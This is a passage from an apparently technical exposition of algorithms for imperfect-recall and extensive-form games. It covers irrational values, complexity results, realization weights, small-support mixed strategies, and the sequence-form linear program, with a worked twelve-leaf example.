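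In Koller and Megiddo's example, the probabilities were irrational but the value was still rational. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, constructed a family of games without absentmindedness whose values are also irrational. The game above belongs to this family, with the bits renamed. Absentmindedness can make the value irrational even without an opponent. In an example by Hansen and colleagues, a player moves left or right three times at the same information set. She loses 2 if she always goes left, 1 if she always goes right, and nothing otherwise. Her best probability of going left is √2 − 1, and her expected loss is again 6 − 4√2.

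An algorithm can get around irrational numbers by giving an approximate strategy, or by deciding only whether the guarantee reaches a given threshold. But even the threshold question can be difficult. If we halve all the payoffs in the modified two-bit game, its value becomes 3 − 2√2. If a fair coin then decides between playing this game and simply losing 3, the value of the whole is −√2. Gimbert and colleagues construct a game with value −√n for any whole number n in this way. Let chance choose with equal probability among such games, with values −√a₁, …, −√aₘ, and a fixed payoff of s. Player 1 can guarantee at least 0 exactly when

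√a₁ + … + √aₘ ≤ s.

This is the Square-Root-Sum problem. The two sides can be so close that a computer needs very many digits to tell which is larger, and in 2020 nobody knew whether the problem is in NP. The results for behavior strategies in the table above therefore allow a small error.

### Payoffs as polynomials

These games produce square roots because the expected payoff of a behavior strategy is a polynomial. Each leaf contributes a product with one factor for each move on the path to it. Gimbert and colleagues show that, conversely, any polynomial can be the payoff of a one-player game.

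They illustrate the construction with the polynomial 3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1. Chance picks one of the four terms with probability 1/4 each. For 3x², the player gets 12 if she goes left twice at an information set where she goes left with probability x, and 0 otherwise. The payoff is 4 × 3 to make up for the probability 1/4. For 5xy, she has to go left once at that information set and once at another, where she goes left with probability y. The other terms work the same way. The squared terms require her to visit the same information set twice, so she is absentminded.

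Finding her best strategy is therefore as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1. The matching complexity class is ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, which lies between NP and PSPACE. It contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Given equations Q₁ = 0, Q₂ = 0, …, let the payoff be −(Q₁² + Q₂² + …), which is never positive and is zero only if all the equations hold. Gimbert and colleagues use this payoff to prove that deciding whether an absentminded player without an opponent can get at least 0 is ∃ℝ-complete. With two players, the problem is at least as hard, and the natural way to state it is to ask whether there are real numbers for player 1 that work against all real numbers for player 2.

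Without absentmindedness, no probability appears twice in the same product. If we hold all but one probability fixed, the payoff is a straight-line function of the remaining one, so a player without an opponent can move it to 0 or 1 without lowering her payoff. Repeating this for every information set leaves a pure strategy, so she never needs irrational probabilities. The one-player problem is NP-complete, and it is in NP because a good pure strategy serves as a short proof. Moving probabilities to 0 or 1 can lower her payoff when there is an opponent, as in the modified two-bit game, because the opponent can choose the smaller of two payoffs, which is no longer a straight-line function.

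### Pure strategies

A player with perfect recall can also face an NP-hard problem if she is not allowed to randomize. Blair, Mutchler and van Lent proved this in 1996 for games with chance nodes, by a reduction from bin packing. Li and colleagues get the same result by a reduction from Subset Sum. They argue that pure strategies are still worth finding because they are easier to predict and verify, which matters in safety-critical systems, and easier for people to learn.

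When the tree has no chance nodes, Hansen and colleagues find player 1's best pure strategy in time linear in the size of the tree. Their first step is to let player 2 see everything. This doesn't help him against a pure strategy, because the players' moves then follow a single path, and he can plan his moves on it in advance. In matching pennies, for example, he beats a player who always shows heads by always showing tails, whether he sees her coin or not.

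Backward induction then works with one change. At each of player 1's information sets, the algorithm finds the worst result of each move over all the nodes in the set and picks the move whose worst result is best. But with chance nodes, play can follow many paths, and player 2 may want different moves on paths that he cannot tell apart. For example, if he has to guess the result of a hidden coin toss, seeing the coin would help him.

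Allowing randomization can thus make the problem easier or harder. With perfect recall and chance nodes, an algorithm can find the best behavior strategy in polynomial time, but finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard. Hansen and colleagues point out that the reverse holds for a forgetful player with no opponent and no chance nodes. Her best pure strategy leads to a single leaf, so an algorithm only has to check which leaves she can reach without making different moves at the same information set. Finding her best behavior strategy is NP-hard, as the game with the left-right pairs shows.

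Li and colleagues work systematically through the combinations for pure strategies. Each side can have perfect information or perfect recall, or be a team whose members each have perfect recall, and the game may or may not have chance nodes. They consider games given as trees or as rules, and also the case where a player knows that her opponent will use one of a few given strategies. If there is only one such strategy and she has perfect recall, she has no real opponent, so one pass through the tree finds her best reply. With two, the problem can already be NP-hard, because player 2 in the Subset Sum game has only two tests to choose from.

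### NP-hard does not mean exponential

Even if P differs from NP, an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time, because there are many running times between polynomial and exponential. One example is 2 to the power √n. For n = 10,000 this is 2¹⁰⁰, which is far more than any practical polynomial but far less than 2ⁿ, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Its exponent is at most a constant times n · log log n / √(log n), which is a vanishing fraction of the number of variables n as n grows. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it too. Both algorithms can also count satisfying assignments. In the 3-SAT game, they could therefore decide in less than exponential time whether the player can guarantee a payoff of 1, and count the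 pure strategies that do so, although solving the game is still NP-hard.

The speed-up does not apply to every game in this section. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that the best algorithms for Subset Sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) time, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The speed-up therefore does not weaken the reduction from Subset Sum to pure strategies.

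The new algorithm doesn't help in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment unless the number of variables and clauses reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, and no computer could store a formula that large.

### Algorithms for forgetful players

Hardness results concern the worst case, and some forgetting does no harm. For example, the payoff xy + (1 − x)y equals y, so a player with this payoff loses nothing by forgetting the move that had probability x. Gimbert and colleagues characterize the polynomials that come from one-player games with perfect recall. If a forgetful player's payoff can be written as one of these polynomials, she can instead solve a perfect-recall game of the same size.

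Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, use the fact that a square is never negative. The absentminded driver's expected payoff, if he exits with probability x, is 1 + 2x − 3x². Since

4/3 − (1 + 2x − 3x²) = 3(x − 1/3)²,

he can never expect more than 4/3, and he gets exactly 4/3 at x = 1/3. In general, the method looks for the smallest number t for which it can write t minus the payoff as a combination of squares and of the constraints on the probabilities. For squares of limited degree, this is a semidefinite program, a relative of a linear program that computers can solve efficiently to high accuracy. Allowing higher degrees gives a better bound on the payoff but a larger program.

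For one-player games, Zheng and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true optimum, and that for almost all games they reach it after finitely many steps. In certain games with a concave payoff, like the driver's, the first step is enough. Without absentmindedness, the number of steps needed depends on the number of information sets. These results are consistent with NP-hardness because the programs grow very quickly. With 20 variables, the main matrix has 231 rows at the second step and about 138 billion at the twentieth.

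With several players, the method searches for an equilibrium in behavior strategies or certifies that none exists. This differs from finding a max-min strategy. For the two-bit game, the correct output would be that no equilibrium exists, although player 1 can still guarantee 1/4.

Carminati and colleagues instead compute mixed strategies by giving the team an imaginary coordinator. She sees only what all teammates know, and before each move she issues an instruction for every situation the acting teammate might be in. Since she remembers her instructions, she has perfect recall. In the two-bit game, she tells the first teammate which bit to pick, so she can tell the second to pick the same one.

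The amount of computation depends on how much the teammates know that she doesn't. Carminati and colleagues measure this by k, roughly the number of information sets she has to consider at once. With b possible moves at each of them, she has up to bᵏ instructions to choose from. As a tree, her game can have up to bᵈ⁽²ᵏ⁺¹⁾ nodes, where d is the depth of the original tree. The researchers reduce the size to at most (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹ times the number of nodes in the original tree by merging positions that differ only in how she reached them. In the 3-SAT game, she may need an instruction for every variable at once, which means choosing among 2ⁿ truth assignments, so the method doesn't save work there.

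They also argued that any algorithm's running time must grow exponentially in k, but their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis has since been refuted, so the result has lost its support, although Fortnow cautions that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. They also showed that the running time cannot be a function of k alone times a polynomial in the size of the tree. This result relies on a weaker assumption about finding groups of k mutually connected points in a network, which the refutation does not contradict.

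In their experiments, k mattered more than the size of the tree. A three-player version of Leduc poker, a small research game, has about 1.3 million nodes but a k of only 4. With two players teamed against the third, their program took 18 seconds to set up the coordinator's game and 11 more to solve it to within 0.001. An earlier method, which builds the team's mixed strategy one plan at a time, had not finished after six hours. Three-player Kuhn poker with 12 cards has only 33,001 nodes, but its k is 24. The coordinator's game did not fit in memory, while the earlier method finished in about a second.

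## Replacing strategies by the weights they put on the leaves

The textbook method of solving the normal form by linear programming is too slow even if neither player forgets anything, because a player with k information sets and two moves at each has 2ᵏ pure strategies.

In Kuhn's poker, the matrix grows much faster than the tree as the number of cards increases. With n cards there are n(n − 1) deals, each with five leaves, and each player has two information sets per card. With 13 cards, the tree has 780 leaves, but each player has 2²⁶ (about 67 million) pure strategies, so the matrix has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

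### The reduced normal form

Many rows of this matrix are duplicates. If player 1 bets at once with a certain card, it doesn't matter what she would have done after passing with it. The reduced normal form merges pure strategies that differ only at information sets that the player's own earlier moves rule out. For each card, player 1 now has three plans instead of four. She can bet, pass twice, or pass and then bet. With three cards, she has 3³ = 27 strategies instead of 64. In an example from *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), a player has four moves at the root and two at a later information set. Only 5 of his 8 pure strategies remain, because only one of the four moves leads to the later set.

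This reduction does not lower player 2's number of strategies in Kuhn's poker. For each card, he has one information set after a pass and another after a bet, and he needs a move for both because player 1 determines which one he reaches. Von Stengel calls such information sets parallel, meaning that the player's own earlier moves do not distinguish them. The number of strategies grows quickly because the numbers of choices at parallel sets are multiplied together. With thirteen cards, player 2 still has 67 million strategies, and player 1 still has 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, because she needs a plan for every card she might get.

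### Realization weights

A pure strategy allows a leaf if it makes all of the player's own moves on the path to that leaf. Under a mixed strategy μ, the leaf's realization weight is the total probability of the pure strategies that allow it. This weight is written μ[σ], where σ is the player's sequence of moves on the path. The definition also applies to players with imperfect recall.

Play ends at a leaf z exactly when three things happen. Player 1 has drawn a pure strategy that allows z, player 2 has drawn one that allows z, and chance makes all its moves on the path. The players and chance draw independently, so the probabilities multiply:

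probability of z = x(z) · y(z) · c(z),

where x(z) and y(z) are the two players' weights and c(z) is the probability of the chance moves.

Suppose player 1 in three-card Kuhn poker holds the 2 and, with probability 1/4, plans to pass and then call a bet. Player 2 holds the 1 and bluffs with probability 1/3 after a pass. This deal has probability 1/6, so the probability of reaching the leaf where player 1 calls the bluff is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/72.

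One player's weights need not add up to 1, because they are not the probabilities of reaching the leaves. In matching pennies, player 1 puts weight 1/2 on each of the four leaves, for a total of 2. As Carminati and colleagues point out, only the product of all the factors is a probability distribution over the leaves.

If u(z) is the payoff at z, player 1's expected payoff is the sum of c(z)u(z)x(z)y(z) over all leaves. Her strategy affects this sum only through its weights x(z). Two strategies with the same weights therefore have the same expected payoff against every opponent strategy, so if one is optimal, the other is too.

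Interchangeable strategies can look very different. Suppose chance deals a player one of k cards, and she says "in" or "out". If she tosses a separate coin for each card in advance, she mixes all 2ᵏ pure strategies. If she instead tosses one coin and says "in" to every card on heads and "out" to every card on tails, she mixes only two. Both strategies put weight 1/2 on every leaf, and the opponent cannot tell them apart because only one card comes up in each play.

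The same trick works if she wants different probabilities for different cards. Let there be three cards, to which she wants to say "in" with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. She draws one random number between 0 and 1 and says "in" if it is below the probability for her card. This mixes four pure strategies:

- "in" with all three cards, with probability 0.2
- "in" with the second and third only, with probability 0.3
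- "in" with the third only, with probability 0.4
- "out" with all three, with probability 0.1

Correlation between two moves does matter when both lie on one path, as in the two-bit game. Playing 00 or 11 with probability 1/2 each puts weight 1/2 on the leaves that follow two zeros, but choosing each bit by a separate fair coin toss puts only 1/4 there.

### Why a few pure strategies are enough

Koller and Megiddo proved in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games* (1996) that every mixed strategy has an equivalent one that uses at most as many pure strategies as the tree has leaves. This is true even without perfect recall.

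For the proof, suppose the tree has N leaves. Each pure strategy gives a list of N numbers, with a 1 for every leaf it allows and a 0 for every other leaf. A mixed strategy's weights are the average of these lists, weighted by its probabilities. If it mixes more than N pure strategies, their lists are linearly dependent, so there are numbers λ₁, λ₂, …, not all zero, such that multiplying each list by its λ and adding the results gives zero at every leaf. Replacing each probability pⱼ with pⱼ − tλⱼ therefore leaves every weight unchanged, for any number t.

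The new probabilities must still add up to 1, so the λs must add up to zero. To show that they do, we fix any strategy of the opponent. Each of the player's pure strategies reaches the leaves with probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of reaching a leaf z is the strategy's list entry for z multiplied by y(z)c(z), a factor that is the same for all her strategies. If we multiply the combined list by these factors and add up the results, we get the sum of the λs. The combined list is zero everywhere, so this sum is zero.

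At least one λ is therefore positive, and the corresponding probability falls as t grows from 0. We stop increasing t when the first probability reaches zero, which removes one pure strategy from the mix. Repeating this leaves at most N pure strategies.

We can take one such step in the card game with two cards and separate coin tosses, where the player chooses in-in, in-out, out-in and out-out with probability 1/4 each. Together, in-in and out-out allow each of the four leaves exactly once, and so do in-out and out-in. We can therefore move all the probability from the second pair to the first, which gives in-in and out-out probability 1/2 each.

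The possible weights form a polytope, which generalizes a polygon to any number of dimensions. Its corners are the pure strategies, with duplicates merged. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in a d-dimensional polytope is a weighted average of at most d + 1 corners. For example, a diagonal cuts a square into two triangles, and every point of the square lies in one of them, so three of the four corners are enough. In the card game, the weights depend only on the k probabilities of saying "in", so the polytope is a k-dimensional cube. The cube has 2ᵏ corners, but each point needs at most k + 1 of them, as in the example with three cards.

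Applied directly to lists of N numbers, Carathéodory's theorem would give a bound of N + 1 pure strategies. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that N are enough, because the polytope never has the full N dimensions. It often has far fewer, and *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) uses a sharper bound of d + 1 for players with perfect recall. To find d, we subtract one from the number of moves at each information set and add up the results. In Kuhn's poker with three cards, d = 6 for each player, so she needs at most seven pure strategies. With thirteen cards, she needs at most 27 of her 67 million.

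Every game therefore has an optimal mixed strategy with a short description, namely a list of at most N pure strategies and their probabilities. When player 1 has imperfect recall and her opponent has perfect recall, the mixed-strategy problem is in NP because this list serves as the proof.

Koller and Megiddo also used small supports to construct the first exponential-time algorithm that finds all equilibria of any two-person game tree. If each player has 2ᵏ pure strategies, each has roughly 2 to the power 2ᵏ possible supports, which is doubly exponential. But there are at most 2 to the power kN ways to pick a list of N pure strategies.

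If a player only needs a nearly optimal strategy, the number of pure strategies she needs to mix depends on her opponent's options instead of her own. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that she can choose uniformly from a list whose length is logarithmic in the number of his pure strategies. She can draw such a list at random from an optimal strategy. The list approximately preserves her guaranteed payoff, but not her weights on the leaves.

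### Finding the short list

For a player with perfect recall, Koller and Megiddo's method turns a behavior strategy into a short mixed one by alternately adding and removing plans, so it never has to write out all 2ᵏ pure strategies. It starts with one empty plan and goes through the information sets one by one. At each set, it replaces every partial plan with one copy for each move and divides the plan's probability among the copies. It then uses the linear-algebra step to remove surplus plans, treating the information sets it has not yet reached as if the player will randomize there. With two moves per set, the list never has more than 2N plans, so the procedure takes polynomial time.

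A player with perfect recall can use the behavior strategy directly, but the conversion is useful when someone has to recommend complete plans. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games*, Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019) study a sender who knows more than the players and sends them private recommendations. They use a polynomial-time conversion of this kind to compute the sender's best scheme for two players who must decide whether to follow the recommendations before seeing them.

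Cheval and colleagues use the conversion to find a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends a complete plan to each player and nobody gains by deviating. They first find an approximate equilibrium in behavior strategies and convert each player's strategy into a short list of plans. The number of combinations of these plans can still grow exponentially with the number of players, so they use the same linear algebra to keep at most 1 + N(N − 1) combinations. Finally, they solve a linear program that adjusts the probabilities to make the equilibrium exact.

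### Wilson's algorithm

The theorem also explained an older observation. Lemke and Howson's 1964 algorithm finds an equilibrium of a two-player matrix game, zero-sum or not. It changes the players' mixed strategies step by step, and each step may add a new pure strategy. In *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form* (1972), Robert Wilson adapted the algorithm to game trees. His version stores only the pure strategies in use and generates others from the tree when it needs them.

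A small matrix illustrates one step. In the full version of an example from von Stengel, player 1's payoffs in the left and right columns are 0 and 6 in the top row, 2 and 5 in the middle row, and 3 and 3 in the bottom row. Suppose player 1 is using the bottom row, and the algorithm starts raising player 2's probability t of choosing the right column from 0. It has to stop when another row becomes as good for player 1 as the bottom row.

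The algorithm starts with only the bottom row, so it first tries t = 1. Player 1's best reply is then the top row, which earns 6 instead of 3. The algorithm adds the condition 6t ≤ 3 and tries t = 1/2. Now the middle row is best, with 2 + 3t = 3.5. Adding the condition 2 + 3t ≤ 3 gives t = 1/3, at which no row earns more than 3. The step ends there, and the middle row enters the mix next.

The algorithm finds each best reply in one backward pass through the game tree, without writing out the matrix. The backward pass requires perfect recall. Wilson found the method fast in practice, because the players ordinarily used only a small part of the matrix. Koller and Megiddo's theorem that no mixed strategy needs more pure strategies than the tree has leaves explains why.

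Wilson's procedure could still use larger mixes than necessary. Koller and Megiddo fixed this by also tracking the weights on the leaves and replacing a large mix with an equivalent small one. This limits how many strategies the algorithm must store, but not how many steps it takes. Von Stengel notes that the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed games, including zero-sum ones.

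An algorithm can also generate pure strategies for teams as needed, as the older method in Carminati and colleagues' experiments does, but finding a team's best reply is NP-hard.

### Which numbers are weights

Since only the weights matter, an algorithm could search for the best N weights instead of 2ᵏ probabilities. It would have to determine whether a given list of N numbers is the weights of some mixed strategy, which is NP-hard for a forgetful player.

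Graph coloring shows why. Chance picks one line from a network of points and lines. The player picks one of three colors for the point at one end, then one for the point at the other. When she colors a point, she knows only which point it is, so each point has one information set, and a pure strategy is a coloring of the whole network. Each line leads to nine leaves. We ask for a strategy that puts weight 1/6 on each of the six leaves where the two colors differ and weight 0 on the three where they match.

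If the network has a coloring in which every line joins two different colors, the player can produce these weights by shuffling the three colors of that coloring at random, which uses six pure strategies. Conversely, if a mixed strategy produces these weights, every pure strategy in its support must be such a coloring, because otherwise some leaf with matching colors would have a positive weight. Deciding whether some mixed strategy produces these weights is therefore the same as deciding whether three colors are enough, which is NP-complete. Even if we know that a suitable mixed strategy exists, finding one means finding a coloring.

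The requested weights can be consistent on every line of a network even when no strategy can produce them all at once. For example, four points that are all joined to one another need four colors if joined points must differ, but the weights use only three, each with probability 1/3 at every point.

If the player remembered the first color she named, she could produce the weights on any network by naming the first color at random and then choosing at random between the other two. For any player with perfect recall, linear equations at the individual information sets are enough to decide whether given numbers are weights.

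## The sequence form and its linear program

A sequence is the list of one player's own moves on the path to a node. The equations that define a player's possible weights use one variable for each sequence. These equations and a table of payoffs make up the sequence form, a description of the game that is about as large as the tree. If both players have perfect recall, solving a single linear program based on the sequence form gives an optimal strategy.

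### A game with twelve leaves

In *Fast Algorithms for Finding Randomized Strategies in Game Trees*, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel (1994) explain the method with a small game whose root is a chance node with four branches.

- With probability 1/5, player 1 chooses l or r. After l the game ends and she gets 5. After r, player 2 chooses p or q, and then player 1 chooses L or R without seeing his choice. If he chose p, she gets 10 for L and 15 for R. If he chose q, she gets 20 for L and −5 for R.
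- With probability 1/5, player 1 chooses c or d and the game ends. She gets 10 for c and 20 for d.
- With probability 1/5, player 1 chooses c or d, and then player 2 chooses s or t without seeing her choice. If she chose c, she gets 20 against s and 50 against t. If she chose d, she gets 30 against s and 15 against t.
- With probability 2/5, the game ends at once and she gets 5.

Player 1 cannot tell the second branch from the third, so the two nodes where she chooses between c and d form one information set. She has two more information sets, one for l or r and one for L or R. Player 2 has two, one for p or q and one for s or t. Player 1 therefore has 2³ = 8 pure strategies and player 2 has 2² = 4, so the normal form has 32 entries. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* uses a variant with the same payoffs in which player 2, instead of chance, moves at the root.

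### Sequences and their equations

Player 1's sequences in this game are the empty sequence ∅ and l, r, rL, rR, c and d. Player 2's are ∅, p, q, s and t. If a player has perfect recall, only one of her sequences, σₕ, leads to each of her information sets h, so each move c at h is the last move of exactly one sequence, σₕc. Her number of sequences is therefore the total number of moves at her information sets, plus one for the empty sequence. In Kuhn's poker with 13 cards, each player has 26 information sets with two moves each, and so has 53 sequences, compared with 67 million pure strategies.

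Let x(σ) be the realization weight of the sequence σ, the probability that player 1's strategy makes all the moves in it. Her weights satisfy

x(∅) = 1,
x(l) + x(r) = x(∅),
x(rL) + x(rR) = x(r),
x(c) + x(d) = x(∅).

The empty sequence and each information set have one equation each. At an information set, the weight of the sequence leading there splits among the moves. The weights of l, r, c and d add up to 2, because player 1 needs a plan for the first branch and another for the second and third, although chance picks only one branch.

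In matrix notation, the equations are Ex = e, with x ≥ 0. E has a row for each equation and a column for each sequence, and e lists the right-hand sides after we move all variables to the left. Blank cells are zeros.

| Equation for | ∅ | l | r | rL | rR | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty sequence | 1 | | | | | | | 1 |
| l or r | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | | | 0 |
| L or R | | | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | 0 |
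| c or d | −1 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 2's weights y satisfy Fy = f and y ≥ 0 in the same way.

| Equation for | ∅ | p | q | s | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty sequence | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| p or q | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | 0 |
| s or t | −1 | | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Why the equations are enough

With perfect recall, a list of nonnegative numbers satisfies these equations exactly when it is the list of weights of some strategy.

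Suppose first that x comes from a mixed strategy. The weight of the empty sequence is 1, because every pure strategy agrees with an empty list of moves. A pure strategy that makes all the moves in σₕ also picks exactly one move at h, so its probability counts toward exactly one of the weights x(σₕc). These weights therefore add up to x(σₕ).

Now suppose we have only nonnegative numbers x that satisfy the equations. At each information set h with x(σₕ) > 0, let the player choose the move c with probability x(σₕc)/x(σₕ). The equation for h makes these fractions add up to 1. When we multiply them along a sequence, they cancel as before and leave the weight of the whole sequence. If x(σₕ) = 0, the weights of all sequences that extend σₕ are zero too, and she can use any probabilities at h. This gives her a behavior strategy with exactly the weights x, which she can turn into a mixed strategy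 by making her random choices in advance.

*Game Theory Explorer* points out that Kuhn's theorem follows from the two halves of this proof. The first half shows that the weights of a mixed strategy satisfy the equations, and the second turns those weights into a behavior strategy.

In the example, the polytope of player 1's possible weights is a triangular prism. The corners of its triangular base are the plans l, rL and rR, and the height of a point is the weight of c. Player 2's polytope is a square. A polytope of this kind can have exponentially many corners even though a few equations and inequalities describe it, just as a k-dimensional cube has 2ᵏ corners but only 2k faces. Hoda and colleagues studied such polytopes in 2010, and researchers commonly call them treeplexes, according to *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026).

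### The payoff matrix

The sequence form also includes a payoff matrix A, with a row for each sequence of player 1 and a column for each sequence of player 2. Each leaf adds its payoff, multiplied by the probability of the chance moves on its path, to the entry for its pair of sequences. For example, the leaf after r, p and L adds 10 × 1/5 = 2 to the entry in row rL and column p.

| | ∅ | p | q | s | t |
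|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 2 | | | | |
| l | 1 | | | | |
| r | | | | | |
| rL | | 2 | 4 | | |
| rR | | 3 | −1 | | |
| c | 2 | | | 4 | 10 |
| d | 4 | | | 6 | 3 |

The row for r is empty because the game never ends directly after that move. If several leaves belong to the same pair of sequences, we add their contributions. Leaves can share a pair only when their paths first split at a chance node, since otherwise one player's moves would differ.

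Player 1's expected payoff is xᵀAy. To compute it, we multiply each entry of A by the weights of its row and column and add the results. This is the sum over the leaves from the previous section, with leaves grouped by their sequences.

The matrix has 12 nonzero entries, one for each leaf. Each of the 32 entries of the normal form is a sum of four of these nonzero entries. For instance, if player 1 plans r, L and c and player 2 plans p and s, the expected payoff is 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 10. The difference in size is modest in this small game, but in Kuhn's poker with 13 cards, the sequence form has 780 nonzero payoffs, while the normal form has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

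### Why the variables are weights

Behavior strategies are also short, so it might seem simpler to use their probabilities as variables. The difficulty is that the expected payoff then contains products of a player's own probabilities. If β(m) is the probability with which player 1 chooses the move m, and player 2 always chooses p, the first branch contributes

β(l) + 2β(r)β(L) + 3β(r)β(R)

to her expected payoff. A linear program cannot contain the product β(r)β(L). Von Stengel presents the sequence form as a change of variables that replaces each such product with a single variable, here x(rL). The payoff is then linear in each player's weights as long as the other player's weights stay fixed.

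Averaging the weights of two plans gives the correct probabilities for a random choice between them, but averaging their behavior strategies may not. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin to choose between two plans. One plays r and then L. The other plays l and specifies R at the later information set, which it never reaches. She then makes both moves r and L with probability 1/2. The average of the two behavior strategies chooses r with probability 1/2 and L with probability 1/2, so it makes both moves with probability only 1/4. Averaging the weights gives the correct 1/2, because x(rL) is 1 under the first plan and 0 under the second.

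### Deriving the program

Player 2 wants weights y that make player 1's best possible payoff as small as possible. We first fix y. The list Ay then contains one known number for each of player 1's sequences, and her best reply solves the linear program

maximize xᵀ(Ay), subject to Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

The next step is to take the dual. It has one variable for each equation in Ex = e, so there is a number w₀ for the empty sequence and a number for each of player 1's information sets. The dual program is

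minimize eᵀw, subject to Eᵀw ≥ Ay.

Since e consists of a 1 followed by zeros, eᵀw is just w₀. To see that w₀ limits what player 1 can get, take any x and w that satisfy their constraints. Then

xᵀ(Ay) ≤ xᵀEᵀw = (Ex)ᵀw = eᵀw = w₀.

The inequality holds because the weights x are nonnegative. By the duality theorem, the smallest possible w₀ equals player 1's best payoff against y.

In the example, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ belong to the choices between l and r, between L and R, and between c and d. The constraints Eᵀw ≥ Ay are

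- for ∅: w₀ − w₁ − w₃ ≥ 2y(∅)
- for l: w₁ ≥ y(∅)
- for r: w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0
- for rL: w₂ ≥ 2y(p) + 4y(q)
- for rR: w₂ ≥ 3y(p) − y(q)
- for c: w₃ ≥ 2y(∅) + 4y(s) + 10y(t)
- for d: w₃ ≥ 4y(∅) + 6y(s) + 3y(t)

The dual variables measure what each information set is worth to player 1. At the choice between L and R, w₂ must be at least what she gets from either move, so its smallest possible value is what she gets from the better one. One step earlier, w₁ must be at least what she gets from l and at least w₂, which is what she can still get after r. The value of w₀ is the 2 from the fourth branch plus the values of the two information sets that she may reach first.

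For a fixed y, this is a backward pass through player 1's information sets. Each sequence that ends with a move at h requires the value of h to be at least the sum of the payoff from ending the game after that sequence and the values of all player 1's information sets that can come next. We can add these amounts because they already include the probability that chance and player 2 make the moves needed to get there.

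In the last step we let y vary too. Player 2's original problem was to minimize over y a maximum over x, and its objective xᵀAy multiplies the two unknowns. The dual replaces the inner maximum with a minimum, so both steps now minimize and we can combine them. The constraints contain w and y only in separate terms, so they remain linear. The result is

minimize eᵀw, subject to Eᵀw ≥ Ay, Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

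Player 2's program for matching pennies is a special case in which Player 1 has only one information set, so the program needs only one variable for the value of an information set.

The same steps for player 1 lead to the program

maximize fᵀv, subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0,

in which v contains a number for the empty sequence and one for each of player 2's information sets. The two programs are duals of each other, so they have the same optimal value, which is the value of the game. Solving one usually yields a solution to the other as well, since standard methods such as the simplex algorithm compute both together.

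### Solving the example

Player 2's choice between p and q affects only w₂. Since y(q) = 1 − y(p), the bound from L is 4 − 2y(p) and the bound from R is 4y(p) − 1. The first bound falls as y(p) grows and the second rises, so their maximum is smallest where they are equal. This gives y(p) = 5/6 and w₂ = 7/3. The move l yields only 1, so w₁ is also 7/3.

The bounds on w₃ are 12 − 6y(s) for c and 7 + 3y(s) for d. They are equal at y(s) = 5/9, where w₃ = 26/3. The value of the game is therefore

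w₀ = 2 + 7/3 + 26/3 = 13.

The actual expected payoff at an information set is its worth divided by the probability that the moves of chance and player 2 allow play to reach it. The choice between l and r comes up with probability 1/5, so player 1's expected payoff there is 7/3 divided by 1/5, which is 35/3, or about 11.67. She prefers this to the 5 she would get for l. The choice between c and d comes up with probability 2/5, and her expected payoff there is 65/3, or about 21.67.

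Solving the third branch by itself would give the wrong strategy for player 2. In that branch alone, he would have to choose s with probability 7/9 to make c and d equally good for player 1. But her choice also applies in the second branch, where d earns her 10 more than c. If he chose s with probability 7/9, she would always choose d, and the information set would be worth 28/3 to her instead of 26/3. He has to choose t more often to make c attractive enough across both branches.

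For player 1, the optimal weights are x(r) = 1, x(rL) = 2/3, x(rR) = 1/3, x(c) = 1/3 and x(d) = 2/3. We can check her guarantee with the constraints of her own program. Let v₁ belong to player 2's choice between p and q, and v₂ to his choice between s and t. Then

- for p: v₁ ≤ 2x(rL) + 3x(rR) = 7/3
- for q: v₁ ≤ 4x(rL) − x(rR) = 7/3
- for s: v₂ ≤ 4x(c) + 6x(d) = 16/3
- for t: v₂ ≤ 10x(c) + 3x(d) = 16/3
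- for ∅: v₀ − v₁ − v₂ ≤ 2x(∅) + x(l) + 2x(c) + 4x(d) = 16/3

The largest possible v₀ is 7/3 + 16/3 + 16/3 = 13. Player 1 can therefore guarantee 13, and player 2 can hold her to 13, so both strategies are optimal. Anyone can check this by substituting the numbers, without knowing how we found them.

The unused move l also illustrates complementary slackness, the general rule that a sequence can have positive weight in an optimal solution only if its constraint holds with equality. The constraint for l is w₁ ≥ 1, but w₁ is 7/3, so l must have weight zero. All the other constraints hold with equality.

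To play the strategy, player 1 chooses L with probability x(rL)/x(r) = 2/3. The weights equal the behavior probabilities here because she always plays r, so x(r) = 1. If the weights were x(r) = 3/4, x(rL) = 1/2 and x(rR) = 1/4, she would still choose L with probability 2/3. If she always played l, x(r) would be 0, and the weights would not determine her choice at the later information set.

### The size of the program

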